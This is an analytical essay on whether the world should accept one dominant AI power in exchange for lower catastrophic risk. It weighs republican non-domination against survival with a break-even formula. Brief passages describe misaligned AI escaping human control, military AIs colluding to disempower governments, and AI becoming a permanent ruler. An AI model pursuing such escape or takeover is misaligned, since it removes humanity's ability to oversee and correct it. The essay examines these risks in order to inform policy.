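# Whether domination by one AI power is an acceptable price for lower catastrophic risk

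## Domination, polarity and catastrophic risk from AI

Advanced artificial intelligence could give whoever controls it a military and economic advantage over everyone else. If one holder's advantage grew so large that no rival could check it, the rest of the world would live at that holder's discretion, however well the holder behaved. Some people would accept such a world because they think a single dominant AI power would make a great war less likely, or would have time to develop its AI systems carefully, while others would refuse it. They disagree partly about what freedom is and partly about how technology and war are likely to develop.

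### Freedom as the absence of a master

Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at its own discretion, without your effective control, whether or not it does so. Non-domination is the condition of persons or peoples whom no one can interfere with in that unchecked way. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have led a revival of the old republican idea that political freedom consists in non-domination. (This republicanism goes back to Rome and has nothing to do with the American party. Skinner prefers the word "independence", since the early writers rarely spoke of non-domination.)

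The usual illustration is a slave with a kindly master. In Pettit's version, from his interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the master is gentle, easily fooled, and lets the slave do almost anything he likes. Isaiah Berlin made famous the view that freedom is non-interference, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices. On that view, this slave has a good deal of freedom, and he gains more as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* presents that gain as a reason to doubt the view. Republicans answer that the slave always acts by permission. Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence*, extends the point to the subjects of an enlightened despot, who are unfree even if their lives are hardly regulated.

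Berlin pictured freedom as a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will, which makes it matter less that they are all open today.

A whole people can also be in the slave's position, and this case is closer to domination by an AI power than the case of an individual slave. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, while declaring that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. On the republican view, the repeal lowered the colonists' taxes without making them any freer. Joseph Priestley complained that a power able to take one penny from them could equally make them "pay the last penny they have".

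Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a more exact account of domination. An agent interferes with your choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates you in that choice if it has the power to interfere at will, or nearly so. Misrepresentation includes manipulation, so an AI system that could talk a population into anything would interfere with people's choices without using force. The dominating agent may be a collective, but Pettit counts only individuals as dominated. If the domination of a nation matters, it matters because of its effect on the nation's members. Not every small vulnerability makes a person unfree. Freedom requires protection of basic liberties such as speech, association and movement, and Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can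 look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Republicans object to uncontrolled power. They often call it "arbitrary", which misleads people into thinking they mean cruel or unjust power. They disagree about what would control it. Some think effective rules and procedures that everyone concerned knows are enough; others think the people subject to the power must have a share in directing it. Pettit illustrates the second view with a woman who gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. He can refuse to return the key, but he does so on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. On either view, the remedy for domination is to bring the master's power under control, and making him a nicer person does not help.

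Some critics argue that non-domination is only a more obscure name for security against interference, an objection that goes back at least to William Paley in 1785. Pettit replies that a reliably benevolent master provides that security but is still a master. If the critics are right, the world would lose little freedom under a dominant AI power that everyone could count on to leave them alone. If Pettit is right, it would lose a great deal, and there is still the question of whether non-domination is a goal to weigh against others or a constraint on what anyone may do to people.

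### One power or several

In a unipolar outcome, one state, coalition, company or AI system has AI power that no rival can check. That actor is the dominant AI power. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors have advanced AI and can check one another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced a stronger notion, the singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere would qualify. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

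A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals, is one way to get to a singleton. In Bostrom's sketch, an agency gains this lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its own security depends. With good enough surveillance, it might also prevent challenges from within, and the order could then last indefinitely. This would be lock-in, meaning that those living under the order could no longer change it.

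On Pettit's definition, an agency that gained a decisive strategic advantage would dominate everyone even if it never used that advantage, provided it knew what it could do, because it could interfere whenever it chose. So a promise of restraint does not answer the republican objection, although it may make a big difference to people's lives.

Polarity and domination are still separate matters. A world republic that its citizens really controlled would be a singleton but would not dominate them. A multipolar world can also contain plenty of domination, since two AI powers might check each other while every other country depended on one of them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal describes the European Union, India, Japan and others as already seeking an advantage in some part of the AI industry so that they can depend less on Washington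 and Beijing.

It also matters who the dominant AI power is, because the possible checks on it differ. A state's own citizens may have courts and elections to use against it, but foreigners have neither, and domination by a state could fall entirely on them, as it did on the colonists.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how a company might stop answering to its government. In one scenario, police, armies and auditors come to need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's systems pull far ahead, only those systems are good enough, and the government then relies on a supplier whose products may be loyal to the chief executive. In another, the company sells its best system to nobody and uses it to develop weapons of its own. Companies also have an advantage in funding. Segal compares over $109 billion of private American investment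 in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. But governments still try to assert their authority. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

Domination by an AI system is the oddest case, because Pettit's account requires a dominating agent with a will and an awareness of its own power, and people will disagree about whether a machine has either. In practice, though, humans would be dependent in much the same way. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would almost never notice in daily life, because it would only enforce a few background conditions such as general security. It would be a nearly pure example of the kindly master. A balance between states does not rule out domination by machines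 either. Cotra points out that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments.

### The catastrophes at issue

Catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Four such events come up in arguments for and against a dominant AI power.

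Great-power war is the most familiar catastrophic risk. AI might make it more likely by speeding up everything except human decision-making. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would settle on his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum in twenty minutes. Loss of control happens when misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, escape human direction. Misuse means people using AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Permanent tyranny is rule by a person or group whom AI has made impossible to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, separately from takeover by the AI itself.

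Permanent tyranny is domination by definition. Loss of control is also domination, unless it kills everyone, because the survivors would live under AI systems with unchecked power over them. War and misuse are not domination in themselves, but they can lead to it when a victor rules the defeated or when the misuse is a bid for power.

Permanent tyranny is itself a catastrophic risk, so someone who would accept a dominant AI power in order to lower catastrophic risk has to count the chance of such tyranny too. Counting only war and loss of control makes a unipolar world look safer than it is. Bostrom gives a reason to think this omission is serious. When a single country goes bad today, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. None of that would work under a bad singleton. Defenders of non-domination also face a problem, because if a race among many AI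 developers ended in loss of control, people would be dominated by AI.

### Who leads in late 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones in AI, by a matter of months on most estimates. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the frontier at the end of November as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese firms building competitive models behind them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Rankings change quickly. ABC News reported in *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's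 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might be as long as nine months, partly because of export controls. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That is compatible with a lag of months, because a small difference in scores can take that long to close. The gap in computing power was much wider in May 2025, when Segal's figures showed that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent (GPUs are the specialised chips that train and run AI). Rankings of released models would also miss any lead that a company kept private.

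Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a lead of months would become dominance if AI begins to do AI research much faster than people can. The follower would speed up too, but each month of the lead would represent far more progress. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace. Segal raises a similar possibility for the middle powers, which might never catch up with systems that rapidly improve themselves.

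Other analysts doubt that a technical lead turns into power so directly. Jacob Stokes argues in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, that building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Gul's account gives reasons to expect China at least to stay close. China has so many capable firms that the failure of one or two would not take it out of the competition, and the food-delivery company Meituan has trained a widely used model entirely on Chinese chips. The record since 2023 supports those who expect rivals to keep up, but it is weak evidence about Cotra's scenario, because AI had not yet sped up research on that scale. Imitation may also get harder. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model to copy a stronger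 one, and this is not possible when the stronger model's owner gives outsiders no access to it.

Some argue that the world should accept a single dominant AI power if that lowers the risk of war or loss of control enough, because people must survive to be free. Others argue that nobody may subject the rest of humanity to such a power for the sake of safety, or that its dominance would not make the world safer.

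## Setting out the choice so that it can be judged

People who would accept a dominant AI power for the sake of safety are claiming that one gamble is better than another. To check the claim, a reader needs estimates of four quantities:

- *m*, the chance of catastrophe if the world stays multipolar
- *u*, the chance of catastrophe once a dominant power is in place
- *t*, the transition risk, meaning the chance that the attempt to gain dominance itself causes a catastrophe
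- *d*, the share of a free future's value that domination destroys

Both *m* and *u* are steady-state risks, meaning that each is the chance of catastrophe under an order that already exists. They have to cover the same period.

### The break-even rule

Let a free future be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. A world that stays multipolar avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *m*, so its expected value is 1 − *m*. A bid for dominance has two dangers to get past. The world survives the attempt with probability 1 − *t*, and then survives under the dominant power with probability 1 − *u*. The future it reaches is worth 1 − *d*. Multiplying these together gives the value of the bid, and the trade pays only if

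$$(1-t)(1-u)(1-d) > 1-m$$

Solving for *d* gives the most that domination may cost:

$$d < 1-\frac{1-m}{(1-t)(1-u)}$$

Suppose that *m* is 20 percent and *u* is 12 percent. (Numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.) If gaining dominance carried no risk, the right-hand side would be 1 − 0.80/0.88, so the bid would be worthwhile only if domination removed less than 9.1 percent of the value of a free future. With a transition risk of 4 percent, the limit falls to 5.3 percent. With a transition risk of 10 percent, the bid is worth at most 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, which is less than the 0.80 expected without it, so the bid would be worse than not bidding even if the dominant power took nothing from anybody.

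The formula is close to one in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. That formula multiplies the chance that we survive this century by the expected value of the future if we survive. The paper illustrates it with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. The break-even rule still holds when the future is worth that little, because *d* is a share of whatever a free future would be worth. But if most countries would depend on one of two AI powers even in a multipolar world, they would have less freedom to lose, and *d* would be smaller.

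Comparing only *m* with *u* amounts to setting *d* at zero. Bostrom has recommended something like this as a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who care mainly about the far future should reject the rule, because many ways of improving the future rival risk reduction in expected value.

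Multiplying averages can also mislead. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent of the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. The average risk is 20 percent, as in the base example, but most of the catastrophes prevented would be in the badly run world, where there is less to save. Suppose domination cut the risk by two fifths in both cases, bringing the average down to 12 percent. With no transition risk, domination would then be worth accepting only if it reduced the value of the future by less than about 1.6 percent, whereas the simple formula puts that limit at 9.1 percent.

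The choice of period also matters, and a longer one can favour dominance. Over two periods that each carry the base example's risks, a multipolar world survives with probability 0.64 and a dominated one with probability 0.77, while the world runs the transition risk only once. The limit on *d* rises to 17.4 percent, and even with a 10 percent transition risk it is 8.2 percent. A longer period strengthens the case for dominance only if the danger of a multipolar world persists. If the danger lies mostly in getting through the arrival of superintelligence, one period is enough, and domination may long outlast the danger that justified it, though a handover that people could rely on would lower *d*.

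### When the bid fails

A bid for dominance might fail without causing a catastrophe. The leader would use up its advantage and its rivals would catch up, leaving the world still multipolar but more hostile than before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this is more likely than advocates of racing suppose. A small lead may not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals can keep the lead small by stealing a model or sabotaging data centres. The attempt also gives rivals a reason to race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the same worry about merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, since China might centralise in response and leave the Western lead no larger.

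If the bid can fail, its value is the average of the values of the dominated world and the more hostile multipolar world that follows failure, weighted by the chance of success. Suppose that half of bids fail and that failure raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 25 percent. With no transition risk, the limit on *d* drops from 9.1 percent to 3.4 percent. With a transition risk of 4 percent, bidding is worse than not bidding at any value of *d*.

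Models of an AI race can leave out what happens after one side wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest between two states that can each race or pause, and that ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that a real loser might carry on building, which would affect both the strategies and the risk of losing control.

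### Errors in framing the comparison

It is easy to make dominance look good by comparing its best version with the worst version of the alternative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development: a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI advances at full speed, and 40 percent if developers first have to make a case that their systems are safe. With *u* at 12 percent and *t* left out, domination could destroy 71 percent of a free future's value and still be worth accepting if *m* is 75 percent, but only about 32 percent if *m* is 40 percent. A dominant power that went at full speed would run much of the same danger, so part of its apparent advantage comes from assuming that it would be careful and its rivals would not. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt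 (2025) likewise estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 to 75 percent, depending on which plan people manage to follow.

The online essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* illustrates the problem. The author puts the chance of good outcomes at 90 to 99 percent if one person securely controls an obedient superintelligence, mainly on the grounds that a ruler with nothing to fear would tend to become a better person. The author compares this with a world in which a great many people have AI that can invent weapons and build stronger AI. The single ruler may well be the better of those two options, but we can infer little from the comparison about a world with a few regulated developers. The author also concedes in the notes that a slowdown or pause would be better than either of the options compared.

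Opponents of dominance can make the same mistake in reverse. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* compares a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one, and treats the fear of runaway AI as largely hypothetical while basing the fear of concentrated power on a century of history. That history is a reason to give *d* real weight, but it doesn't make *m* small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentration nor diffusion is "automatically safe", since the result depends on accountability and on whether institutions can constrain whoever holds the power.

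Forethought's paper on a single Western project makes a fairer comparison. It compares a single project with several companies that are regulated by government and may also scrutinise one another and compete to look safe. It also considers a well-designed single project, with checks and balances and many companies selling access to its models. It concludes that centralising is probably a net loss because it concentrates power, and that no one should feel very confident that it would be good.

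Many comparisons leave out *t* because they begin with the dominant power already in place. In the base example, that omission alone makes a losing trade look like a winning one. The opposite error is to count all the dangers of a race as dangers of the bid, while assuming that the multipolar world would otherwise be calm. If rivals would race whatever the leader did, those dangers belong in *m* as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent who is certain to race. They reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that restraint makes it less likely.

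The choice also rarely has only two options. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026) and companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly and in the open. The project's *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than forecasting it. Rodriguez and Cox report that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if the world follows it.

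Adding a third option to the base example, one with that 15 percent risk and no domination, raises the value a bid for dominance has to beat from 0.80 to 0.85. With no transition risk, the limit on *d* then falls to 3.4 percent. With a transition risk of 4 percent, the bid is worse than the third option even if *d* is zero. However, those who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If an attempt at a slowdown has a 20 percent chance of working and otherwise leaves the risk at 20 percent, it is worth 0.81, and the limit on *d* is about 8 percent. A third option therefore counts for little unless governments have a good chance of bringing it about. A bid for dominance that may fail has to be discounted in the same way.

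Whether states would keep to a pause depends partly on how much they fear losing control. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states might compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If a safe defeat counts as zero, the model's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once each state thinks losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that expects its rival to race will keep racing until that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those values, the states could either both pause or both race, depending on how much they trust each other.

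A third option can also reduce freedom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to verify compliance. If the coalition could impose limits at its own discretion on countries with no control over it, it would dominate them, and this option would need its own *d*.

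Finally, some comparisons count permanent tyranny as survival because people are still alive under it. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and Forethought's model treats a future locked into almost no value as one that humanity has not survived. The break-even rule gives the same result whether tyranny is counted in *u* or *d*, as long as it is counted exactly once. Suppose a dominant power had a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise took away no freedom. Then *d* would be 10 percent, above the 9.1 percent limit even with no transition risk. Counting the tyranny as a catastrophe instead would raise *u* from 12 to 20.8 percent, just above *m*, and the trade would fail by the same margin.

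Ten percent is not an outlandish figure, since the essay in favour of extreme concentration allows a 1 to 10 percent risk of very bad outcomes. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much gloomier and think liberal democracy is unlikely to survive even an American victory in the race. A tyranny could also be worse than no future at all and so have negative value, in which case *d* could exceed 100 percent. One reason for pessimism, given in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, is that people who seize power are likely to be less moral than average.

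Not every tyranny would be permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. A regime that later generations might overthrow could destroy much of the expected value without ending the potential. The break-even rule uses expected value, so such a regime still adds to *d*.

### Whose loss, and whether it has a price

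The formula doesn't specify whose good counts. Forethought's model is about the far future. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, a long slowdown does harm that the formula omits, because people die while they wait.

Domination would also harm some people more than others. Suppose one person in twenty lives in the dominant country and loses nothing, while everyone else loses 6 percent of the value of a free future. The average loss is 5.7 percent. With a 4 percent transition risk, this exceeds the limit of 5.3 percent, so the trade is a bad one for the world as a whole. It still looks good to the dominant country, which can set its own *d* at zero.

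Anyone who uses the formula also assumes that a large enough cut in risk could justify losing non-domination. People who regard non-domination as a constraint deny this. On their view, a *d* of 1 percent would not make it permissible to subject the rest of humanity to a dominant power, even if every other number supported the trade.

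## The case for weighing non-domination against survival

Pettit, the best-known living republican theorist, treats non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997) as a goal that a state should promote rather than a constraint. Someone who treats peace as a constraint refuses to fight in any war, whatever follows, while someone who treats it as a goal would fight one war to prevent two. Similarly, someone who treats non-domination as a goal may accept some domination if it leaves people less dominated overall.

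Treating non-domination as a goal lets a state weigh gains in it against losses. Pettit wants a republic both to protect people from private masters, such as husbands and employers, and to keep its own power from becoming arbitrary. These aims can conflict, because officials strong enough to free everyone from private masters could abuse their powers. A state under an absolute constraint against holding uncontrolled power might therefore have to leave much private domination alone. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, take the goal approach and want institutions that maximise the non-domination people can expect to enjoy. They add that people usually value non-domination because it contributes to well-being. If that is the reason, it makes sense to compare non-domination with other things that contribute to well-being, including survival.

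In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett argues that it is wrong to cause or permit unnecessary domination, and that societies should minimise whatever domination they can avoid. They should minimise the expected total across all their present and future members, "counting the domination of each member equally" (quoted by the Basic Income Earth Network, BIEN).

Suppose a warlord is about to enslave five villages, and the only way to stop him is to put a sixth under a general's unchecked command. If the domination would be equally severe and last equally long in each village, Pettit's goal of promoting non-domination and Lovett's goal of minimising total domination both favour giving the general command. But if the general could stop the warlord while answering to the villagers, his unchecked command would be unnecessary, and Lovett would call it wrong.

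Unlike this general, a dominant AI power would dominate nearly everyone, so there would be hardly any other villages for it to save. It would reduce the number of masters, but nearly everyone would still have one. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* discusses the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's "Wild West", where there is no law and anyone can kill anyone else by shooting first. If domination means unchecked power, each of a hundred residents has ninety-nine masters. If one resident then collects all the guns, 9,900 relations of domination shrink to 99, but 99 of the hundred people still have a master. If domination instead requires unequal power, there was none until that resident collected the guns.

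The comparison favours a dominant power more if it prevents a domination much worse than its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that superintelligence could let one state replace international anarchy with hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might itself "become the hierarch". Suppose every catastrophe took this form, and the AI dominated all the survivors completely and permanently. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in a multipolar world and 12 percent under a dominant power. If complete domination of everyone counts as 1, and a multipolar world that avoids catastrophe contains no domination, the expected total of domination is 0.20 in the multipolar world and 0.12 plus 0.88 times the badness of the dominant power's rule in the other. Lovett's sum then favours the dominant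 power only if its rule is less than about 9 percent as bad as the AI's, even if gaining dominance carries no risk, which is the same limit the break-even formula gave.

### The survival argument

Those who want a dominant AI power for the sake of safety are often thinking of extinction, and extinction provides a simple argument for weighing freedom against survival:

1. Non-domination is something that people enjoy, so there have to be people to enjoy it.
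2. Extinction would leave nobody to enjoy it, then or later.
3. Anyone who wants people to enjoy as much non-domination as possible therefore has a reason to prevent extinction, even if they value nothing else.
4. If a dominant AI power would make extinction less likely, they have a reason to accept one.

The first step depends on what we think freedom is. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, defines one kind of freedom purely negatively, as having no master, and observes that a solitary hermit has it. If the absence of masters were all that mattered, an empty planet would be as good as one full of free people. On Pettit's account, a free person also has a secure standing among others in the exercise of basic liberties, which only the living can have.

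Lovett's principle is to minimize the total domination suffered by the members of a society. Read literally, it is satisfied by extinction, because a society with no members has no domination. I think this case falls outside the principle's purpose, which is to tell a society how to arrange its institutions. On the same literal reading, a dominated future gets worse the longer it lasts and the more people it contains. The badness of domination therefore gives nobody a reason to keep humanity going, so the survival argument has to start from non-domination as a good worth promoting.

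Anyone who does see it as such a good should accept the first three steps. The fourth is much weaker. Non-domination is lost if humanity goes extinct, but it is also lost if humanity is completely and permanently dominated. Someone who valued nothing else would be indifferent between these outcomes and would want the best chance of a free future. In the example, staying multipolar offers an 80 percent chance of one, while humanity has an 88 percent chance of surviving under a dominant power. Suppose that power would either give up its position soon or keep it forever. Accepting it would improve the odds of freedom only if the chance of its giving up power were above 91 percent. If the multipolar world had a 90 percent chance of ending in extinction, a chance of about 11 percent would be enough.

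So the argument gives republicans a strong reason to prevent extinction, and a reason to accept a dominant power if the danger is extreme or if people can expect to be free again. But it gives them no reason to think that a permanent loss of freedom is a minor harm, since for someone who cares only about freedom, that loss is as bad as extinction.

Most people also care about things other than non-domination. Kolodny counts love and friendship among the greatest goods of human life, and people have had both under masters. Someone who values these goods highly can reasonably say that life under a dominant power would be far better than no life at all. But that argument depends on love and friendship, and the point that the dead are not free adds little to it.

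### A master who can be trusted

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should not want a superintelligence to exist, even a friendly one, because they would live as its pets. "Benevolence is not enough", he writes, making the republican point that even a kindly master dominates. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) accepts most of this argument, including that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but questions whether we should want to be entirely free from domination.

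Luck applies Sparrow's argument about AI to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and no one could remove God from power or face God as an equal. If Sparrow is right about AI, we should also want God not to exist. People who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, therefore have to reject some step in Sparrow's argument. Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free.

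In support, Luck describes two futures. In both, people grow decadent on technologies that a friendly superintelligence has helped them build, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI is able to act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity, and concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible given an agent that would interfere only when interfering was right. Luck finds a parallel in Anca Gheaus's work on parenting. Gheaus argues that removing all of parents' unchecked power would deprive children of care and intimacy, so parents should keep some of it, in the least dominating arrangement available.

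The two futures give good reason to think that domination can be better than letting people commit an enormous atrocity, but much less reason to accept power over people who threaten nobody. Luck's conclusion also covers only an agent that interferes for the right reasons, so it is little help in defending domination by a state or a company. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would qualify either, and says that building one might be very bad. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) object in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that the proposal is highly problematic if we understand how such an AI works, and even more so if we don't. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. People who gave up that ability because they trusted their ruler could not correct the mistake if they were wrong.

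Still, Sparrow's argument may not hold if the alternatives to domination are worse. Luck compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Luck says nobody should board such a plane, but a footnote assumes that the other options are no worse. If staying on the ground would probably mean extinction, a person who hated the idea of being a pet might board anyway.

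### Power that nobody uses

Niko Kolodny raises a more basic doubt about whether unexercised power over others is a wrong in itself. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that our real objection to having a master is to being made inferior to another person. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains the disagreement with a gentle giant who goes to live on a hill near a community and could overpower it but has no wish to. Republicans generally say that the giant dominates the community, while Kolodny thinks no one there is the giant's inferior. As Pettit summarises his account, unequal power makes someone inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. Kolodny complains that republicans are objecting to a merely possible world in which the giant behaves badly.

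He also argues that if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, nobody can escape it. Your neighbours could always band together and overpower you, even if the law forbids it. If he is right, nobody could be free from domination with or without the extra safety, so non-domination is a poor reason to turn that safety down.

Pettit replies that Kolodny fails to distinguish an existing agent that can interfere with you from one that might come to exist. Neighbours who have never thought of acting together are not an agent with power over you, since they are unaware of having any. But a café full of hostile racists dominates a person who walks in, provided each knows the others would back him up. You should worry about a future dominator in proportion to how likely one is. An existing dominator gives you a further complaint, no matter how unlikely it is to interfere.

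This reply matters for the choice between a unipolar and a multipolar world. If some state or company might one day gain unchecked power, people can discount that danger by its probability. Under a dominant AI power, they would already be dominated, so they could not discount the domination as a mere possibility.

*Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race and gender in republican thought, reports a related objection, that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not whether it is possible. Lovett and Pettit answer that republicans care about probability too, because protecting people means making interference unlikely whatever the powerful happen to want.

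Other republicans narrow the idea of domination. Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) argues that a person dominates another only if their power is built into the structure of society, which excludes a mugger who has caught someone alone and whom any passer-by could stop. Kolodny answers that this is a theory of social hierarchy, and that it confirms his view of domination as an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, one about invasion and one about rank. The dispute matters less for a dominant AI power, which would hardly be an opportunist like the mugger, since no one else could stop it.

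Kolodny's view does little to excuse such a power either. Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, lists factors that make unequal power less objectionable on Kolodny's account, for instance that it is episodic, that people can escape it, or that those subject to it have equal influence over it. A state that ruled the world through AI would probably have none of these features, and if its leaders expected deference, Kolodny would object to that too. His objection is weaker when the ruler is a machine, because he thinks that only natural persons can stand above one another. An AI system that governed quietly from the background would therefore make nobody inferior to it. According to Pettit, Kolodny does allow that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable, though less clearly so than inferiority. Someone who agrees with Kolodny should think that such a system takes away less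 than an empire that demands deference, a distinction that Pettit's account does not make.

### What makes domination cost more

If non-domination can be outweighed, the amount of domination matters. Luck quotes Pettit as writing in his 1997 book that non-domination comes in degrees of both "intensity and extent".

Under Lovett's principle, the number of people dominated matters directly. Even if an American dominant power spared its own citizens, that would exempt only about 4 percent of the world's population. Future people count too, so domination that lasts for many generations has many more victims.

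The reach of the power matters because people lose more freedom when someone can control their basic liberties than when someone can control only trivial choices. Its reach includes everything the holder could interfere with if it chose. Bostrom's unobtrusive singleton would interfere with very little, but if it could interfere with anything, republicans would count its reach as total. People would lose far less freedom to a body that could shut down unlicensed AI chips but could do nothing else to anyone.

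Even a small chance that domination is permanent can account for most of the expected loss from it. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million years ahead of it. A century of domination would take up 0.01 percent of that time. If there is a 5 percent chance that the domination never ends, the expected share rises to about 5 percent. Those who care mainly about people alive today would give the century much more weight, since most of those people would spend the rest of their lives under the dominant power.

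It also matters who could end the domination. Subjects who could end it whenever they liked would have a good deal of control over the ruler, so it would dominate them much less. If only the ruler could end it, they would remain at its discretion until it did, even if it eventually kept its word.

Weighing freedom against survival therefore does not justify every dominant power that makes the world safer. On Lovett's principle, if a narrower, shorter-lived or more easily removed power would reduce the risk about as much, the additional domination is unnecessary and imposing it would be wrong.

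## The case for treating non-domination as a constraint

Lovett's principle would still let someone dominate the whole world if nothing milder could keep it safe. A constraint would forbid such domination even if it would prevent worse domination by someone else.

### Limits on what anyone may do

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will burn down part of a town unless the sheriff punishes a man he knows to be innocent. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", where the goal is the fewest violations overall, the sheriff should punish the man, because the mob would violate many more people's rights. Nozick instead thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. Pettit treats non-domination as something to promote,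 which is closer to the utilitarianism of rights.

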